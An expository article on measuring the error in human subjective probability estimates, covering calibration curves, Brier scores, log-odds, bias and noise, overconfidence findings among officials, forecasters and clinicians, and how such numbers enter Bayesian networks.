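# How Wrong Human Probability Estimates Are, and How to Represent the Error in Automated Reasoning

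## Stated probabilities and what counts as an error in them

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something, with 0 for impossible and 1 for certain. Weather forecasters, doctors and intelligence analysts state such numbers at work, and some computer programs use them as inputs to calculate other probabilities. One rule of thumb puts the error in a human input at about 0.1 to 0.2. Testing that rule requires a definition of "error", and it is not obvious how to define error for a probability.

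Suppose a road manager gives a 0.7 probability that heavy snow will close a mountain pass before morning, and in the morning the pass is open. This is little evidence that she was wrong, because she had allowed a 30% chance of it. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of early research on such judgments, took the view that a probability expresses a purely internal state and that reality contains no "correct" value to compare it with. If a statement assigned 0.7 turns out to be false, that does not invalidate the probability. But if a judge assigns 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 prove true, they wrote, something is wrong with the judge's numbers.

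An error in a probability is always relative to some standard. Four standards are in use, and the same answer can meet one and fail another.

### Four standards of comparison

The most direct comparison is with a known frequency. If the road authority has a log of 200 earlier nights of heavy snow, and the pass closed on 120 of them, the frequency is 0.6 and the manager's answer of 0.7 is 0.1 too high. This is the closest thing to error in ordinary measurement, but the log is only a sample. With a true rate of 0.6, the share of closures in 200 nights would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.035. The log also applies only if tonight resembles those nights. If the manager knows that one of her two ploughs has broken down, 0.7 may be a better answer than 0.6.

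Most questions come with no log. For these, one can pool a person's answers to many different questions and compare them with the outcomes. If the manager is well calibrated, about 70% of the events to which she gives 0.7 should happen. Calibration tests how she uses numbers over the long run, but it can miss large errors in single answers. If half of her 0.7s go to events with a chance of 0.5 and the other half to events with a chance of 0.9, about 70% of them will happen and her calibration will look perfect, although every answer was off by 0.2.

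We can check a stated probability without knowing the outcome by comparing it with the same person's answer on another occasion. If the manager says 0.7 on Monday and 0.5 on Thursday, with the same information both times, at least one answer is off by 0.1 or more, whatever the right value is.

Finally, stated probabilities can break the rules of probability. A manager who gives a 0.7 probability that the pass will close and 0.4 that it will stay open has made an error whether or not it closes, because the two must add to 1. The usual argument for avoiding such errors is the Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. *Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a person who believes both a statement and its denial to degree 0.51. This person would pay $1.02 for a pair of bets that together pay exactly $1.

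Psychologists call this test coherence and a comparison with the facts correspondence. The terms come from Hammond, whose work *The uses and abuses of the coherence – correspondence distinction* reviews. Coherence is easy to check but proves little about accuracy. Probabilities of 0.01 for closing and 0.99 for staying open add up to 1, but may still be badly wrong. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a forecaster who obeys the rules of probability will expect to be well calibrated, though the forecaster may turn out not to be. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) found in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that the forecaster will always expect this if they learn every earlier outcome before making the next forecast. Without that feedback, on a set of interchangeable events, the forecaster will expect it only if they regard the events as independent of each other.

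### Calibration and the calibration curve

To draw a calibration curve, a researcher collects many answers to questions whose truth is known or soon will be, sorts the answers into groups (everything from 0.60 to 0.69, say), works out what share of each group proved true, and plots that share against the average answer in the group. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Suppose the road manager answers 200 questions over a winter, with these results:

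| Stated probability | Questions | Events that happened | Share that happened | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50 | 29 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 38 | 0.76 | 0.14 |

The calibration gap is the stated probability minus the share of those events that happened. Her stated probabilities are closer to 1 than the outcomes justify, so she is overconfident and all three points lie below the diagonal. At the low end of the scale, overconfidence puts points above the diagonal, as when someone gives 0.1 to events that happen a quarter of the time. Lichtenstein and colleagues found overconfidence in most of the tasks they reviewed.

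Small groups of answers make the curve unreliable. A perfectly calibrated person who says 0.7 twenty times will see 14 of the events happen on average, with a standard deviation of about 2, so a share of 0.6 or 0.8 is not unusual. With 100 answers, the standard deviation of the share is still nearly 0.05. A measured gap of 0.1 can be miscalibration or chance, depending on how many answers it is based on.

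Perfectly calibrated forecasts can also be useless. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives the example of a place where dry and rainy days alternate forever. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.5 every day is perfectly calibrated. One who says 0.1 before each dry day and 0.9 before each rainy one is off by 0.1 at both levels, but anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would prefer the second forecaster.

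### The Brier score

The Brier score captures that preference. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An answer of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A person who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. In the alternating climate, the 0.1-and-0.9 forecaster scores 0.01.

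Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared differences between forecast and outcome for both rain and no rain, so his score ran from 0 to 2 and a constant forecast of 50% scored 0.5. Later authors often halve this score, so readers need to check which version each paper uses before comparing scores.

How does a calibration gap show up in the score? Write p for the stated probability and q for the share of such events that happen. The average score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which multiplies out to p² − 2pq + q. Adding and subtracting q² then gives

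average score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the same derivation for answers sorted into groups. The first part is the squared calibration gap, and the second is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows q exactly. For the questions where the manager said 70%, p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, so the parts are 0.01 and 0.24. They add to 0.25, the same score she would have gotten on those questions by saying 50%.

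Over all 200 questions her score is about 0.237, of which the calibration gaps account for only 0.010. An error of 0.1 in a probability is hard to see in a Brier score, because squaring makes it small and chance variation in the events outweighs it. The error still affects the ranking. The events happened 63.5% of the time, and if she had said 0.635 to every question she would have scored better, at 0.232. Her ability to tell likely closures from less likely ones improved her score by about 0.005 (this part is called resolution), but her overconfidence worsened it by twice that.

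Squaring the difference between the answer and the outcome gives the honest answer the lowest expected penalty. If the penalty were the plain distance between them, a person who believed 0.7 would do best to say 1, with an expected penalty of 0.3 instead of 0.42 for the honest answer. *Assessment, criticism and improvement of imprecise subjective probabilities for a medical expert system* (Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull, 2013) makes this point in criticizing an earlier study that had used plain distance.

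### Odds and log-odds

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 0.7 means odds of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 |
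| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 |

Probabilities are limited to the range from 0 to 1, while log-odds have no limits, so the size of an error depends on which scale is used. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 and going from 0.89 to 0.99 are both changes of 0.1 in probability, but the first is a change of 0.41 in log-odds and the second is a change of 2.5, about six times as large. Log-odds are often the more sensible measure, because a bridge with a 0.89 chance of surviving the winter has an 11% chance of collapse, while one with a 0.99 chance of surviving has only a 1% chance of collapse.

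Log-odds also make it simple to update a probability on new evidence. If a new fact is twice as likely when the pass closes as when it stays open, it doubles the odds of closure, which adds 0.69 to the log-odds whatever the starting point. The manager's 0.7 goes from odds of 2.33 to odds of 4.67, or a probability of 0.82.

### Bias and noise

Suppose the right standard is the closure rate in the earlier log, where the pass closes on 60% of snowy nights. On five occasions, with the same information each time, the manager gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Her average is 0.7, so her bias, or average error, is 0.1. Her noise is the scatter of her answers around their own average, which has a variance of 0.02 and a standard deviation of about 0.14.

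Each single error is the bias plus a deviation from the average answer. Square this sum and it has three parts: the squared bias, the squared deviation, and twice the product of the two. The deviations average to zero by definition, so the product drops out over many answers. What is left is

mean squared error = bias² + noise variance.

For the manager, the sum is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03. The squares of her five errors are 0.01, 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09, and their average is also 0.03. The square root of 0.03 is about 0.17, a fair figure for how far off one of her answers typically is.

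Averaging the five answers removes the scatter within them but leaves the bias of 0.1 unchanged, so bias needs a different remedy. Measuring bias requires a standard outside the person, but noise can be measured without knowing the truth, by comparing repeated answers from one person or answers from several people who face the same case. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, interviewed by Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, pointed out that noise is invisible in any single judgment and said he suspected that it does more harm than bias in many situations.

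### What "plus or minus 0.1" can mean

A statement such as "0.7, plus or minus 0.1" can mean at least three things. The 0.1 may be a standard deviation. It may mark a range that contains the right value 95% of the time, or some other percentage of the time. Or it may be a hard limit, so that the right value is certainly between 0.6 and 0.8.

*Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM, 2008), the international guide to uncertainty in measurement, gives rules for converting a statement such as 0.7 ± 0.1 into a standard deviation. If the 0.1 is already a standard deviation, it stays 0.10. If it marks a 95% range and the errors are normally distributed, dividing by 1.96 gives 0.051. If it is a hard limit and all values within it are equally likely, dividing by the square root of 3 gives 0.058. Under the first reading, roughly a third of the true values lie outside 0.6 to 0.8 if the errors are normally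 distributed, while under the last none do. The guide advises against the "±" format wherever possible because readers interpret it differently.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues ran into the same ambiguity when they asked three children's heart specialists for the chances of various findings in newborns with various heart defects, and let them answer in ranges. For one defect, the doctors expected 30 to 40% of babies to show grunting. Nobody had told them what a range should mean. The researchers later chose, "somewhat arbitrarily", to read it as a two-to-one chance that the true frequency lay inside, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.05. If the doctors meant a 95% range, the standard deviation would be about half that.

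JCGM also advises correcting for a bias of known size instead of widening the range to cover it, and this applies well here. The manager's answers are 0.1 too high on average, with a standard deviation of 0.14, so a good summary of her next answer of 0.7 is 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.14. Reporting "0.7 plus or minus 0.17" would give the right typical error but put the centre 0.1 too high.

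### Where the numbers enter a program

A belief network, also called a Bayesian network, is a graph in which each node is a variable and the arrows between nodes show which variables depend directly on which. Every node has a table of probabilities, one row for each combination of values of the nodes that point to it. A small network for the mountain pass has three nodes in a chain: heavy snow affects whether the pass closes, and closure affects whether a delivery arrives late. It needs five numbers, and a person could supply them all:

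- the chance of heavy snow, 0.3
- the chance that the pass closes, 0.7 with heavy snow and 0.1 without
- the chance that the delivery is late, 0.9 if the pass closes and 0.2 if it stays open

The manager's 0.7 is now one of five entries in a table, from which a program can calculate probabilities that nobody stated. The chance of closure is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28, and the chance of a late delivery is 0.28 × 0.9 + 0.72 × 0.2, or about 0.40. The program can also work from effect to cause. If the delivery turns out to be late, the chance that heavy snow fell rises from 0.3 to 0.52.

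The tables grow quickly. A node with r possible values needs r − 1 numbers for every combination of values of the nodes pointing to it (Perkusich, Nunes and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support*). If closure depended on snow, wind and the state of the ploughs, its table would need eight numbers if every node had two values, and 54 if every node had three. A program can estimate these numbers from records when data are plentiful, and some recent systems get them from a language model, but experts have to supply them when data are scarce.

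van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (2013), in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, built a network for cancer of the oesophagus whose 40 variables called for about a thousand probabilities. One typical question described a patient with a tumour of a certain shape, less than 5 cm long, and asked how likely it was that the tumour had grown into a particular layer of the oesophageal wall but no further. A question like this is about a frequency: among patients of this kind, what share? So the entry has a right value, at least in principle, and the input error is the difference between that value and the number the doctor gives. The researchers did look for the frequencies first. The disease is rare in the Netherlands, the hospital's records were too thin, and the published literature had hardly anything in usable form, so every one of the thousand numbers came from the same two doctors.

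## Overconfidence and how large it is

Psychologists have studied overconfidence more than any other error in probability estimates. Their measurements of it range from slightly below zero, which means people were too cautious, to more than 0.3. The size depends on who answers, what the questions are, and whether people learn how their earlier answers turned out.

### Three errors with one name

Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* separates three errors that researchers have called "overconfidence". Overestimation means believing you did better than you did, as when a student expects 8 right answers out of 10 and gets 6. Overplacement means wrongly believing you did better than other people. Overprecision means being too sure that you know the truth. It is easiest to see when someone gives a range for an unknown quantity, such as the length of a river, and the true length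 lies outside it.

These errors do not always go together. Moore and Healy found that on difficult tasks people overestimate their own scores but mistakenly believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, people underestimate their scores but mistakenly believe they did better than others.

Overprecision bears directly on stated probabilities. Someone who gives 0.9 to statements that turn out true 70% of the time is too sure that she knows the truth. If she picked the answers herself and called each of them 90% likely to be right, the same gap means she also overestimated her own performance. Overplacement has no direct bearing, because stating a probability doesn't involve comparing oneself with other people. Some experimenters ask people to rate, from 0 to 100%, how likely it is that a statement someone else wrote is true. Others let people choose the likelier of two answers and rate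 their confidence in the choice from 50% to 100%.

### A survey of national security officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports the largest public collection of probability judgments by national security officials, with 63,130 assessments by 1,894 people from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The participants were students at four military colleges, one each in Canada, Norway and the United States and one run by NATO. These colleges teach officers at about the rank of colonel and civilians from foreign ministries and intelligence agencies. Between 2015 and 2023, nineteen cohorts took an online survey as part of their courses, and in most cohorts more than 90% of the students took part. This high participation reduced the risk of bias common in surveys of officials, where few people usually reply and those who do may differ from those who do not.

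In each survey, people estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most statements concerned present facts, so Friedman could score the answers at once and show each person the result.

Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and statements that they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. A 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1, but the actual odds for statements given that chance were about 1.3 to 1. Near the top of the scale, the share of true statements rose little as the officials became more certain, from 55% at a stated chance of 80% to 62% at 95%. When the officials gave a chance of 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

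The mean Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 that a constant answer of 50% would score. Most of the officials (68%) scored worse than that constant answer, and 16% scored worse than someone picking numbers at random would on average. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but overconfidence worsened their scores by more than this knowledge improved them. Statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time. The average score on these was about 0.354, the sum of the squared calibration gap (0.33², or 0.109) and the remaining uncertainty (0.57 × 0.43, or 0.245). Had the officials answered 57% instead, they would have scored 0.245. Friedman calculated that 96% of them would have scored better by being less certain in every answer.

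All nineteen cohorts were overconfident, and Friedman found no significant difference between men and women or between soldiers and civilians. He also compared the officials with 775 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who answered the same survey as one of the cohorts. Statements that these people judged 80% likely were true 55% of the time, the same rate as for the officials. Years of professional work on international affairs seem to have done little to improve the officials' calibration.

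The officials' 90% answers were 33 points too high and their 10% answers were 22 points too low. If overconfidence were the only error, the two gaps should match, because giving a statement 10% is the same as giving its opposite 90%. Either the officials tended to believe the statements they read, or the survey happened to contain too many plausible false ones. To test this, Friedman wrote questions in two opposite versions and gave each official one version at random. Half might be asked for the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the same question with the names swapped. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%, or slightly less because a tie is possible. Across 280 questions they added up to 110% on average, and the sum exceeded 100% for 244 of them.

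A rough calculation connects this to the unequal gaps. Suppose a lean towards agreement raises every answer by b points, and overconfidence adds c points of error at both ends of the scale. The gap is then c + b at 90% and c − b at 10%, so gaps of 33 and 22 give c = 27.5 and b = 5.5. The sum of 110% implies nearly the same lean, about 5 points per answer. Most of the officials' error was therefore overconfidence in both directions, with a small bias towards "true".

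Officials were also overconfident when they expressed uncertainty in words, as they usually do, so the overconfidence does not come from the unfamiliar percentages. In four of the survey waves, Friedman asked a random subset of participants to choose from seven phrases in US intelligence guidance, which run from "remote" to "almost certainly". In about 13,500 answers, the statements that people called almost certain were true 68% of the time, and those they gave a remote chance were true 12% of the time. A coarse scale of phrases loses some information.

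Overconfidence also affects forecasts, not just answers about quiz-like facts. Friedman collected 2,546 forecasts on questions such as whether Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022, and scored them once the answers were known. The officials were even more overconfident about these, but the forecasts may simply have been harder, so this is not evidence that people judge the future worse than the present.

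All these numbers come from quick survey answers by people who were told not to look anything up. Specialists filling in the tables of a belief network and analysts writing intelligence reports give each number far more thought. Friedman argues that first impressions matter anyway, because they anchor later judgment and because officials often decide under time pressure. This is a good reason to expect some of the error to remain after reflection, but the survey did not measure how much.

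### Slower and more careful judgments

The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 of their forecasts, made by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. The forecasters could update their answers whenever they liked and saw their Brier scores on a leaderboard, and most spent several hours a week forecasting. On average they were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely and were right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by only about 2 percentage points.

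The gap was wider at the top of the scale. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time, and forecasts that people called certain came true 84% of the time. Friedman reports a larger gap for the same project, with 95% forecasts coming true about 85% of the time. His figure comes from the calibration curves in Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, which cover only the first two years. Even that 10-point gap is less than a third of the gap for Friedman's officials, whose 95% answers were 33 points too high. Some of the false certainty came from people who made up their minds early and never returned to the question. Mellers and colleagues found that forecasts of 100% were right about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of a question's life, and about 90% of the time when made in the last fifth.

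A small average gap can hide larger errors by individuals. Among forecasters who worked alone and had no training, Moore and colleagues measured a mean overconfidence of 4.3 points, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points between people. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points for a forecaster who answered 65 questions, the average number. That leaves a real standard deviation between people of roughly 7 points, enough for some to be overconfident by 10 points while others were slightly underconfident.

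Self-rated expertise had no strong relation to calibration. In the second year, the forecasters on average placed themselves below the middle of the group in expertise, but they still overestimated the chance that their forecasts were right. Moore and Healy describe this combination for difficult tasks.

Professional analysts can be underconfident. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts from the internal reports of 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a probability on a nine-step scale from 0/10 to 10/10, and outside experts coded what happened. About 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%, and the mean Brier score was 0.074. On average, the stated probabilities were 7.6 percentage points closer to 50% than the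 outcomes justified.

Two exclusions may make these analysts look more accurate than they were. Some forecasts used words too vague to convert to a number, and about a fifth of the numbered ones had outcomes too ambiguous to code. When Mandel and Barnes counted the vague forecasts as 50%, the Brier score rose only to 0.097. In a larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, they translated the verbal probabilities in 2,013 forecasts into numbers and again found very good calibration with some underconfidence. They suspect that accountability explains these results, because the analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers. Managers and colleagues also helped shape the final numbers.

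Because the error had a consistent direction, a simple rule could remove most of it. Mandel and Barnes multiplied the log-odds of every forecast by 2.2, which turns 0.75 into 0.92, and the typical distance from perfect calibration fell from 12.7 points to 4.2. They chose 2.2 to fit the same forecasts, and they warn other organisations not to copy the rule without studying their own forecasting records. Friedman's officials would need the opposite correction, since moving a stated 90% to 57% requires multiplying the log-odds by about 0.13.

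Not all intelligence analysts are as cautious as the Canadians. Friedman cites a study by Nicholas Miller of 199 US intelligence judgments about nuclear proliferation, which were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. He also cites a study of 99 forecasts by US analysts, which were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

### Hard questions and selected questions

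Most of the early evidence came from the laboratory. In a typical experiment, people chose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and rated their confidence from 50 to 100%. In the review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, people were usually overconfident, and those who said they were certain were commonly wrong about one time in five. Moore and colleagues cite a 2000 review by Juslin and others in which the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9 percentage points.

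Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported in 1977 that the gap between confidence and accuracy depends on how hard the questions are. In this hard–easy effect, people are overconfident on hard questions but show little overconfidence, or even underconfidence, on easy ones. Suppose people average 75% confidence on every quiz because they cannot tell which quizzes are hard. They will look 15 points overconfident on a quiz where they get 60% right and 15 points underconfident on one where they get 90% right. Part of the effect is arithmetic, since someone who is always right cannot be overconfident. Random variation in the answers also contributes.

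The Canadian forecasts seem to contradict this, because underconfidence was larger for the harder ones (a median of 0.106, against 0.044 for the easier ones). Mandel and Barnes take this as evidence that easy questions do not explain the analysts' caution. But even the harder forecasts were not hard by laboratory standards. The analysts scored 0.91 on them and 0.97 on the easier ones, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of events from non-events. Forecasters that accurate have little room to be overconfident. At the other extreme, most of Friedman's officials scored worse than they would have by always answering 50%.

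A more serious objection is that experimenters create overconfidence by the way they choose questions. Imagine someone who judges which of two cities is larger by asking which has an international airport. If this rule works for 80% of all pairs of cities, she is justified in being 80% confident. An experimenter who wants an interesting quiz will favour pairs with a surprising answer, and the rule may work for only 40% of those. The person taking the quiz then looks 40 points overconfident, though there is nothing wrong with how she uses probabilities. Gerd Gigerenzer and two colleagues made this argument in 1991. When they drew pairs of German cities at random, the overconfidence disappeared.

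A recent measurement also fits the objection. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), about 500 people predicted the winners of a week's games, which no experimenter had picked for difficulty. They expected to get 58.7% right and got 60.6%, so the group was not overconfident on average. However, they estimated their overall success and did not rate each game, and the average hides individuals who were far off in either direction.

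But large gaps also appear when nobody selected the questions. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, researchers who led clinical trials gave probabilities for their own trials. On average, they gave a 59.6% chance of success on the trial's main measure, and 43.3% of trials succeeded. They gave a 78.8% chance of recruiting enough patients, and 42.7% did. They gave a 72.2% chance of closing on time, and 13.4% did. The Brier score for closing on time was 0.52, about twice as bad as answering 50% every time. Hope and a stake in the result probably contributed, so excess certainty is only one of the causes.

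The Good Judgment Project shows that difficult questions don't always produce large overconfidence. IARPA left out questions it thought had a chance below 10% or above 90%, which removed the easiest ones, and the forecasters were still only 2 points too confident on average. In Friedman's survey, question selection cannot explain why answers to opposite versions of the same question added up to 110%, but it could explain some of the remaining 27 points. His figures are best read as the error to expect when people answer hard factual questions quickly, without feedback, on subjects only loosely tied to their daily work.

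A small number of outcomes can also mislead. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* gives a mean Brier score of 0.40 for forecasts about whether five cancer studies would hold up when other scientists repeated them. None did. With every outcome at 0, the score is the average of the squared probabilities, so 0.40 corresponds to a typical forecast of about 0.63. The evidence that suggests extreme overconfidence here comes from only five outcomes, even though people made hundreds of forecasts about them.

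### Feedback and training

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. They judge the same kind of event every working day and soon learn what happened. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from US programmes that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for rain and temperature.

Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, checked 1.4 million rain probabilities from the US National Weather Service against the rain that fell between late 2008 and 2010. The forecasts were too low by 0.02 to 0.06 on average, depending on the season and the number of days ahead. Some of this shortfall may be because the Service's website did not show the lowest probabilities and the researchers counted missing figures as 0. Brier scores ran from 0.09 for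 the next day in the cool season to 0.13 for three days ahead in the warm season.

Bickel and colleagues found that most of the stated probabilities failed a strict test of calibration, but with so many forecasts the test detects very small errors. If the Service says 20% on 25,000 occasions, a difference of 0.7 of a percentage point from the observed frequency is enough to fail. The Weather Channel, a commercial provider, did worse at the ends of the scale. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) found that its near-term probabilities were well calibrated between 0.4 and 0.9 but not below 0.3 or above 0.9. Weather forecasters also have computer guidance when they choose a number, so their record reflects more than the effect of practice on human judgment.

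People without daily feedback can learn to be less sure. Friedman showed 689 randomly chosen officials a short text at the start of their survey. It included the calibration curve of earlier cohorts and an explanation that almost everyone would have scored better with less certainty. The officials spent two minutes on it on average. Their mean Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the 643 officials who did not see it, an improvement of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Their answers were on average 23 points away from 50%, compared with 28 points in the other group, and this added caution accounts for 91% of the improvement. The officials who read the text still did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time.

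Longer training did more in the Good Judgment Project, though its forecasters started from a much smaller gap. Moore and colleagues randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, with or without about an hour of training. The training taught forecasters to look up how often similar events had happened, average several opinions, and watch for overconfidence and excess caution. It also included tests with feedback on their accuracy.

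| Condition | Confidence (%) | Right (%) | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9 | 60.7 | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5 | 61.5 | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8 | 62.9 | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3 | 63.6 | 0.7 |

The benefit lasted through the forecasting year. Experience alone helped much less, and people with three years in the tournament were about as well calibrated as people with one.

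Earlier training experiments had weaker results. Moore and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment in which people had 45 minutes of instruction and then 22 hour-long test sessions. The participants improved, but the gains faded and carried over poorly to other kinds of question. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, 69 young doctors diagnosed 12 cases each, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 0.18 on average. Feedback made no overall difference, but it lowered the doctors' confidence in their correct diagnoses.

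That result illustrates a worry Mandel and Tetlock raise in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*. Intelligence agencies warn analysts against overconfidence and hardly mention underconfidence. Mandel and Tetlock expect such blanket warnings to make everyone more cautious, including those who were already too cautious, and so to make intelligence assessments less informative. Two minutes of warning helped Friedman's officials because nearly all of them were overconfident, but the same text would probably have made the Canadian analysts' estimates worse.

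### Ranges that are too narrow

A system may need quantities, such as the number of days a repair will take, as well as probabilities. Experts often give these as ranges, and the ranges are usually too narrow, an error called overprecision. In a 1969 experiment, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked business students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true values of various unfamiliar quantities. About 2% of the true values should have fallen outside the ranges, but around 40% did. If the errors were normally distributed and the ranges correctly centred, the ranges needed to be almost three times as wide. Feedback roughly halved the share of misses, but it was still about ten times too high.

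Experts who work with a quantity every day can do far better. *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) reports on four Denver forecasters with an average of 26 years of experience. Two of them gave one range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the day's highest or lowest temperature, and another that they thought had a 75% chance. Over 132 forecasts, the ranges contained the temperature 45.5% and 73.5% of the time. For forecasts a full day ahead, the figures fell to 39.4% and 66.7%, because the forecasters made their ranges barely wider than for forecasts 12 hours ahead.

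The other two forecasters received ranges of fixed width, 5 and 9 degrees Fahrenheit around their best guess, and estimated the probability that the temperature would fall inside each. For the 5-degree range they said 60% on average, and the temperature fell inside 46% of the time. For the 9-degree range they said 80%, and it fell inside 66% of the time. Both estimates were 14 points too high. Only two people used each method, so the difference between the methods may come from the people rather than the form of the question. Still, these forecasters were specialists with years of practice in probability forecasting, and no experimenter selected the weather they forecast.

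Careful measurement does not remove overprecision either. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge compiled the best available values of physical constants and gave the speed of light as 299,776 kilometres per second, with an error of 4. The modern value is 299,792, which differs from his by about four times the stated error. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, compared published values with those that physicists accepted later and found that such misses were much more common than the stated errors implied. A stated error usually reflects the scatter of the measurements and leaves out any flaw they all share.

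### Gaps by population and task

The table gives gaps in percentage points. "Too high" means the stated figure was higher than the share of events that happened or answers that were right.

| People and task | Stated (%) | Happened or right (%) | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security officials, quick survey, "90%" answers | 90 | 57 | 33 too high | Friedman |
| Security officials, quick survey, "10%" answers | 10 | 32 | 22 too low | Friedman |
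| Online workers, same kind of survey, "80%" answers | 80 | 55 | 25 too high | Friedman |
| Laboratory quizzes, average of many studies | – | – | 9 too high | Juslin and others, cited by Moore and colleagues |
| Tournament forecasters, all forecasts | 65.4 | 63.3 | 2 too high | Moore and colleagues |
| Tournament forecasters, "95%" forecasts | 95 | 90 | 5 too high | Moore and colleagues |
| Tournament forecasters, "certain" forecasts | 100 | 84 | 16 too high | Moore and colleagues |
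| Canadian intelligence analysts, written forecasts | – | – | 8 too close to 50% | Mandel and Barnes |
| US weather service, rain, next day, cool season | 20.1 | 21.8 | 2 too low | Bickel and colleagues |
| US weather service, rain, three days ahead, warm season | 15.8 | 21.9 | 6 too low | Bickel and colleagues |
| Denver forecasters, temperature, own 50% ranges | 50 | 45.5 | 5 too high | Murphy and Winkler |
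| Denver forecasters, temperature, fixed 5-degree ranges | 60 | 46 | 14 too high | Murphy and Winkler |
| Medical residents, diagnoses | – | – | 18 too high | *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* |
| Trial leaders, success on the main measure | 59.6 | 43.3 | 16 too high | *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* |
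| Trial leaders, closing on time | 72.2 | 13.4 | 59 too high | *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* |
| Members of the public, winners of games | 58.7 | 60.6 | 2 too low | *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* |

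## Biases that distort particular kinds of estimate

Overconfidence can affect any stated probability, but other biases appear only with certain questions. The same clinician may be off by 8 percentage points on one question about a patient and by almost 50 on the next. The biases that enter a system therefore depend on which estimates its builder asks people for.

### The probability of a cause given the evidence

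When a test comes back positive, a doctor wants to know the probability that the patient has the disease, written P(disease | positive), where the bar means "given". Studies of the test instead measure its sensitivity, P(positive | disease), and its specificity, P(negative | healthy). Calculating P(disease | positive) from these with Bayes' rule also requires the base rate, the share of similar people who have the disease.

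Take a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%, so that 5% of healthy people test positive. Bayes' rule divides the chance of a true positive by the chance of any positive:

P(disease | positive) = (1 × 0.001) / (1 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.02.

Among 100,000 people, 100 have the disease and all test positive, but so do 4,995 of the healthy people. So only 100 of the 5,095 people who test positive have the disease.

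Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, put this question to 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in US primary care. The median answer was 95%, but the correct answer is about 2%.

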